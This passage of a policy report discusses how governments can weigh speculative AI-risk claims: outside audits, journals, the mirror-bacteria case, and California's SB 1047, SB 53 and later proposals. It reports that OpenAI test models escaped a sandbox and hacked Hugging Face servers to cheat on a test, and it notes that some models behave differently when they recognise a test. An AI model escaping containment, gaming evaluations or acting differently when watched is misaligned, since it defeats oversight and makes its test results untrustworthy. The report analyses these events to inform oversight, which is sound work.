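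METR's verdict makes it less likely that Anthropic's argument is sound, so by Ord and colleagues' formula, an official's estimate of the risk should move away from Anthropic's very low one. The verdict does not show that the risk was high, because the size of that change depends on how dangerous the model would be if the argument were wrong, and a review of the argument alone cannot establish that.

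Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes a later and closer review of Anthropic, which METR published in November. METR's researchers interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, the researchers disagreed on some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail they could give.

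Companies also decide whether these reviews happen. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August report but had not. A reviewer's financial ties to the company matter too. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that people in this role should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

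Even an independent evaluator with full access would have trouble predicting how a model will behave in new situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is hard to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings tested.

### A new journal and a new barrier

Researchers who study AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have also started a journal designed to avoid some of the usual problems. The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, with a nominal deadline of four weeks and bonuses for finishing early. For each accepted paper, a reviewer will write a public "reviewer abstract" explaining its strengths and weaknesses. An official could learn much more from that than from knowing only that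 the paper passed review.

The organisers tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They budgeted about $850 per paper and saw very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the abstracts. In 2026 the journal appointed eight senior editors, began inviting selected papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

Many speculative claims will not qualify for the Alignment Journal, which wants theorems, formal frameworks or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Its editors will reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and tests of dangerous capabilities that bring no theoretical advance. They are also unlikely to review papers on governance. They might therefore turn away the institute's report on loss of control without any reviewer finding a mistake in it. The journal also gets most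 of its money from funds concerned with AI safety, and many of its editors work in the field, so reviewers could share the authors' assumptions, although the organisers intend to recruit some reviewers from neighbouring disciplines.

Such arguments have also become harder to post as preprints. In October 2025 arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post theirs, announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review generally does not count. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that AI had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. Researchers can still post ordinary papers without peer review.

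This rule is especially likely to affect speculative arguments because they often contain no new results. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2019 preprint about systems that learn unintended goals, was mostly argument. Langosco and colleagues tested part of the idea two years later. If a moderator today classed such a paper as a position paper, a journal or conference would have to accept it first.

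Authors can submit position papers to NeurIPS and ICML, which both now review them, or post unreviewed arguments on repositories other than arXiv, on forums or on their own websites. The Alignment Journal normally requires a preprint but makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate repository does not permit. An official who treats arXiv as a minimum standard should know that an argument may be missing from it because of the type of paper it is in. A position paper that arXiv accepted under its new rule has passed a check that a research preprint on the site may not have passed.

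### Two weeks to assess an attack

Cryptographers can sometimes check a worrying claim quickly. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately sent several of them mathematical results about lattices that an internal AI model had found. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions, and they underlie two new US encryption standards. According to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, the company published the results on 30 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group released its assessment the same day.

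This panel has 21 independent cryptographers, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. As MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains, they found that Anthropic's attack could beat earlier methods on much larger problems than the standards use. Attacking the standards themselves this way would take far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. The panel therefore advised organisations to keep adopting the standards, but to build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

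Early access gave the panel time to answer a precise question: whether the new attack required fewer computing resources than the old ones. A computer had already checked Anthropic's proofs, but Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a formally verified proof does not necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it. Specialists still had to work out what the proofs meant for security.

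Two weeks was enough only for an initial assessment, and the panel expects researchers to improve the attack. The secrecy also let rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread for several days before anyone outside a small circle could read the papers. A company may also share only its successes. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that one panel member, Chris Peikert, had asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks too, because these help researchers judge how secure a system is.

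Cryptographers have also exposed a false alarm this quickly. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a paper describing a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. If correct, it could have undermined the standards, which the US government had not yet adopted. Other experts found an error in eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. Checking can be slower when AI does the research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Claude took about a week to develop the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct.

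A similar panel could check whether the records of an AI experiment support what a company says about it. It would have more trouble deciding how close the experiment came to a loss of control, because researchers have no agreed unit for measuring that, whereas cryptographers can measure an attack by counting its steps.

### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which most specialists had believed, is that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify that each step follows from the previous ones. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)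 that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also posted a refutation.

People could check the result without trusting OpenAI or waiting for a journal. They only had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean meant the same as the hypothesis, which is much easier than following the whole proof. An official who had relied on expert consensus a month earlier would have been wrong.

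Claims about AI risk rarely come in a form that Lean, a proof checker, can verify. Turner and colleagues' theorem about power-seeking is an exception because it is mathematics. But critics of the theorem mostly accept the proof and doubt that the agents it describes resemble real AI systems, a question Lean cannot settle.

Perhaps AI models could judge informal arguments as human reviewers do. Baig, Joren and Benton tested a related skill in *TASTE* (August 2026), which asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match or beat the model's score about 4% of the time, and a lucky score is more likely when the best of several models is picked. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and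 GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The human figure is also well short of 100%, so the experts' labels are imperfect, and a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. But an official has no good way to tell when, and should not treat a model's approval of a safety argument as a substitute for review. AI seems more useful for narrower jobs, such as looking for errors in a proof or in code. The Alignment Journal is considering giving its reviewers an automated report on each paper, which would cost $30 to $50 and take about half an hour.

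### Mirror life

Biologists have recently checked a speculative danger, mirror bacteria, without observing one. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules in the opposite form. Nobody has made one, but chemists can make mirror-image proteins and short pieces of mirror DNA, and some researchers hoped to build a whole cell.

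In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might be extremely dangerous. Immune systems detect and destroy microbes partly with molecules that fit the microbes' own, and these might not fit the mirror versions. The viruses and other organisms that limit natural bacteria might be unable to attack mirror ones. If mirror bacteria escaped and found enough food, they could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and it might be impossible to remove them from the environment.

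The article was a few pages long. The scientists made their detailed case in a technical report of about 300 pages, which they posted in a Stanford University repository. An official following a strict peer-review-only rule could have read the warning in *Science* but would have ignored the report that explained it.

The group included immunologists, ecologists, plant disease specialists and people who work on synthetic cells. Some were sceptical of the danger at first. Kate Adamala, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project, which is better evidence of sincerity than a signature.

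The scientists could not test a mirror bacterium without making the thing they feared, so they divided the danger into parts. Ordinary gut bacteria can live on glycerol, a simple molecule that is identical to its mirror image, so mirror bacteria could presumably live on it too, even though most food has the wrong handedness for them. Some evidence about immunity came from a 1993 experiment in which mice made antibodies to a bacterial protein but not to its mirror image. Neither result shows that a mirror bacterium would cause a catastrophe, but the opposite result in either case could have weakened the warning.

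Because the report was public, other researchers could look for mistakes. Scientists discussed it at conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Ting Zhu, a leading researcher on mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms were still a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research. The group behind the report also wanted work on mirror molecules to continue, because some could make long-lasting drugs. The remaining dispute was largely about which research to restrict.

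UNESCO responded officially to an unreviewed argument about a year after it was published, though its recommendation does not prove that the danger is real. AI risk is similar in that the feared event has no precedent and could be irreversible, and many of the people warning about it work in the field. Researchers can also test parts of the AI argument on existing systems, as they did with the misplaced coin and the insecure code.

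However, the biologists started with a well-tested theory of how immune systems and enzymes recognise molecules, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of advanced systems. Some AI models also already behave differently because they are being tested, which bacteria do not do. The boundary between making mirror molecules and making a living mirror cell is fairly clear, but AI systems improve gradually, and experts disagree about which capability would make them dangerous.

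The scientists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so critics had time to examine the report before anyone could build one. Following their recommendation would also have disrupted little existing work, because no company was selling mirror bacteria and few laboratories were trying to make them. Under a similar recommendation for AI, some of the world's richest companies would have to stop improving their main product.

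## What can governments do while the evidence is incomplete?

Unlike mirror bacteria, advanced AI systems already exist and companies improve them every few months, so governments may have to decide what to do while specialists are still checking the claims. Besides banning the technology or doing nothing, governments can take measures that produce the missing evidence or that are useful even if the danger is imaginary. They can also prepare measures that take effect only if someone observes a warning sign.

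### Why waiting may not fill the gaps

Casper and colleagues doubt that officials who wait for more evidence will get a balanced picture. Companies decide what to reveal about their own systems, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. For example, developers can test whether a model openly insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but it may still describe members of that group in subtly less favourable terms. Tests can also mislead. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

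Money may influence which questions researchers ask. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla reported in 2020 that a large majority of the computer science professors they studied had worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights or ethical principles.

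These are good reasons to think that published research misses some harms, but they don't show how serious those harms are. A company's motive for hiding a danger is not evidence that the danger exists. People who worry about AI also choose what to study, and Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on scheming relied too much on striking anecdotes. So published work on loss of control could exaggerate the problem while companies keep quiet about real accidents, and waiting would not correct either bias.

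### Fifteen ways to get better evidence

Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with process regulation, which would supply some of the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, one of which is a public institute to study risks and test systems. Nine others would require developers to document what they do. Developers would register their most advanced systems, describe each system and its intended uses, assess its risks, have an independent outsider assess them too, and explain how they plan to reduce them. They would also monitor each system after release, and document their security, their computing power and any procedure for shutting a system down.

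Two more measures would let people outside a company act on these documents. The authorities would see them in full and the public a redacted version, and courts could compare one company's documents with its competitors'. The last three measures are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of serious incidents.

The measure about courts addresses a problem with leaving documentation to companies. A company that writes down a danger creates evidence that it knew, and that evidence can lose it a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about this, with the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw. If every developer must assess risks in writing, a company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing, and one whose assessments are much less detailed than its rivals' may look negligent. But the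 rule could backfire if companies have lawyers write assessments too bland to be used against them in court.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked how many of the measures seven governments had adopted. The European Union had enacted nine in full and five in part, China three in full and six in part, and South Korea three in full and five in part. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute. Brazil had adopted none, although it was considering a bill that covered several. No government fully required independent risk assessments. These counts are well out of date, and they do not measure how well any of the rules worked.

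Some of the researchers whom Casper and colleagues had criticised for vagueness made similar proposals that July. In *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to test models before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harm after release. They also want legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, because a company can otherwise close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. The two groups now seem to agree on most process rules and to differ mainly on how much evidence governments need before imposing a restriction.

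### What paperwork costs

Casper and colleagues consider the cost of registration negligible, but they are more cautious about the cost of the full list of measures. They respond to the objection that the list would burden developers by arguing that process rules are generally much lighter than substantive ones. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments.

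California has since provided a test of this claim. Its 2025 law, SB 53, makes developers of the most advanced models publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the law might cost the state's emergency office a few million dollars a year. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

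If companies already do these things, a law requiring them adds little burden, but we may also learn little from it. Anthropic argued that competition could give companies a growing incentive to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that a law would stop them. That seems a good reason to make these practices mandatory while companies still follow them.

Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, asked for changes. They complained that a company could pay $1 million for an error in its paperwork and that 15 days might be too short to find out what happened in an incident. They also warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the confidential risk summaries that companies must send to the state every three months. The last concern is reasonable, because a collection of documents about how AI models could cause a catastrophe would be valuable to someone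 who wanted to cause one. The state can reduce the risk by guarding the summaries better or by collecting less detail, but collecting less detail would also reduce what officials learn.

Another objection to process rules is that the information they produce may lead to restrictions or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They think it would be strange to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses.

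Their reply assumes that people will interpret the information correctly. A register of incidents leaves out the millions of uneventful uses, so it can make a technology look more dangerous than it is. American health agencies have this problem with their database of illnesses reported after vaccination. Anyone can submit a report, and campaigners have repeatedly cited the totals as if the vaccines had caused every illness. An AI incident register would be less misleading if the government also published figures on how much people use the systems.

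### Measures that help even if the danger is not real

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose that, instead of restricting AI, governments adopt policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. For example, fixing security holes in a hospital's software protects it from ordinary criminals as well as from AI. If a policy's ordinary benefits exceed its cost, officials don't need to work out how probable a catastrophe would have to be to justify it.

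Narayanan and Kapoor also ask for less justification when the stakes are lower. They think governments could use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects to prepare for job losses, because these preparations do not need a justification that every reasonable person would accept.

This approach avoids most of the argument about probabilities, but it excludes any measure whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. A regular drill in which a company practises shutting down its most advanced model might have no other use. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of losing control of AI could reasonably want the drill anyway, since it would cost very little.

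General preparedness is a broader version of the same idea. One example is Finland's policy on security of supply, which *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* recommends. A Finnish agency keeps reserves of grain, fuel and medical supplies, and plans with companies how to keep electricity, payments and communications working in a crisis. When the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, the agency could release masks from its stores without anyone having had to predict the pandemic. It also spent millions of euros that spring on new masks that proved unsuitable for hospitals, and its director resigned.

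Such reserves would help people through a blackout or cyberattack, whether a person or an AI system caused it. They would help much less if an AI system took control permanently, because emergency supplies only help people hold out until things return to normal. Preparedness is therefore worthwhile, but it is not a full response to a claim about extinction.

### Commitments with a trigger

A government or company can also decide in advance how it will respond if a particular event occurs, as in the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024. The response places no burden on anyone until the event occurs.

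The main difficulty is choosing a trigger that someone can measure in time. Anthropic promised in its own policy to apply stronger security and stricter filters to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological ones. In May 2025 it applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was that capable, though it had not established that it was. Waiting for proof of a dangerous ability would probably delay protections too long, but requiring them until a model is proven safe might cover almost every advanced model.

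It also matters who does the testing, because a company that would have to delay a product after a bad result has a reason to test it gently. Independent testers can help with that. But some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and independent testers have trouble with this too.

Lawmakers often decide which models a rule covers by how much computing goes into training them, because developers know that amount before they begin. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, since a smaller model may be more harmful than a larger one. Casper and colleagues still defend such thresholds for process rules, where a mistake usually just creates unnecessary paperwork. A rule that stopped a company from releasing a model would need a better criterion.

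### California's two bills

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined process rules with substantive ones. It would have required safety plans, audits and a shutdown mechanism, and made developers more clearly liable for harm. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train.

The evidence for the bill was mostly argument and testimony. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that companies had financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The committee said the bill targeted models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so studying existing models could not have settled whether the future ones would be dangerous.

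Newsom appealed to empirical evidence in the veto message, but according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He worried that the bill would hold back useful innovation and appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published by a group of experts in June 2025, recommends more transparency, outside assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It draws on the history of tobacco, energy and the internet as well as on research about AI. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies manage their own risks and disclose how they do so, while governments and outsiders check what the companies say.

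SB 53 implements part of that advice. It requires large developers to publish a report with each new model and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law is almost entirely process regulation and sets no standard that the models or the frameworks have to meet.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. This excluded near misses, which are among the most useful evidence about a danger that has not yet happened.

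### What SB 53 has produced

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Marta Ziosi and 12 others, says the law is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. The law requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so anyone can compare them and officials can check whether companies follow them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

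The public has learned less about incidents. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* exempts companies' incident reports from the state's public records law and requires the emergency office to send its first summary to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Until that summary appears, outsiders cannot tell how much evidence this part of the law has produced.

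The law also missed the year's best-known incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI models with reduced safeguards in a supposedly isolated environment. The models got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security hole. OpenAI said the models had been looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

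California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law mainly covers incidents that injure people or cause a catastrophe, along with cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls. People learned about the break-in because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI announced its part in it. SB 1047 might have covered the break-in, because it defined incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm.

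In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring for this kind of behaviour during training and testing. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition laws. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI's lack of transparency left the extent of the problem unknown. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI laboratory faced the same challenge.

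### Back to the vetoed ideas

Newsom ordered state agencies in September to propose stronger rules, and they reported in November. Several of their recommendations resemble parts of the bill he had vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yes | No | Yes, by licensed auditors |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement | The state could also order it |
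| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 48 hours |
| Limits on AI that designs AI | No | No | The state could set them |

California's proposed shutdown power would let officials act only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to choose the mildest measure that worked and lift it when the danger passed. These conditions would make a false alarm much less harmful. But the power is useful only if someone notices the danger, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped.

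Auditors are supposed to provide the evidence, and the proposals would give them access to the models. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The agencies therefore suggest that the state, rather than the companies, might assign auditors.

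The power to limit AI that designs its own successor has the least evidence behind it, since researchers still disagree about whether AI improving itself in this way would accelerate out of control. The same proposals would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Requiring disclosure first would be sensible, because the figures would help officials decide whether a limit was necessary and where to set it.

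None of this is law yet. Newsom has drafted a bill and wants legislators to pass it before he leaves office in January, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

The state moved from transparency to proposals for shutdown orders in about a year, which opponents of process rules could call a slippery slope. But the evidence that changed Newsom's mind came largely from incidents that SB 53 did not require anyone to report. Supporters of SB 1047 could say the hack proved them right, although nobody knows whether the bill would have prevented it. The clearest mistake was excluding near misses from the reporting rules. Including them would have required some paperwork from companies, but the state would not have had to depend on a victim or a developer to disclose them.

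### Matching the action to the evidence

A government can respond to a speculative claim in stages, asking for more evidence for steps that are more costly and harder to reverse. The following table is this report's synthesis, and none of the researchers named here has proposed it in this form. Its examples concern the claim that AI systems could escape human control. In the last row, a short and narrow restriction needs less evidence than a broad or permanent one.

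| Action | Evidence that could justify it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paying attention | A coherent argument from people who know the subject | Ask two specialists who disagree to check an institute's report |
| Funding research | An argument with at least one step that researchers could test | Pay for independent tests of whether models resist shutdown |
| Requiring disclosure | Early signs in existing systems, or good reason to think companies have evidence that nobody else can see | Make developers report every escape from a test environment, even if it does no harm |
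| Restricting an activity | Findings that independent specialists have confirmed, and good reason to think the restriction would reduce the danger | Halt a model that its developer cannot contain, until the developer fixes the problem |
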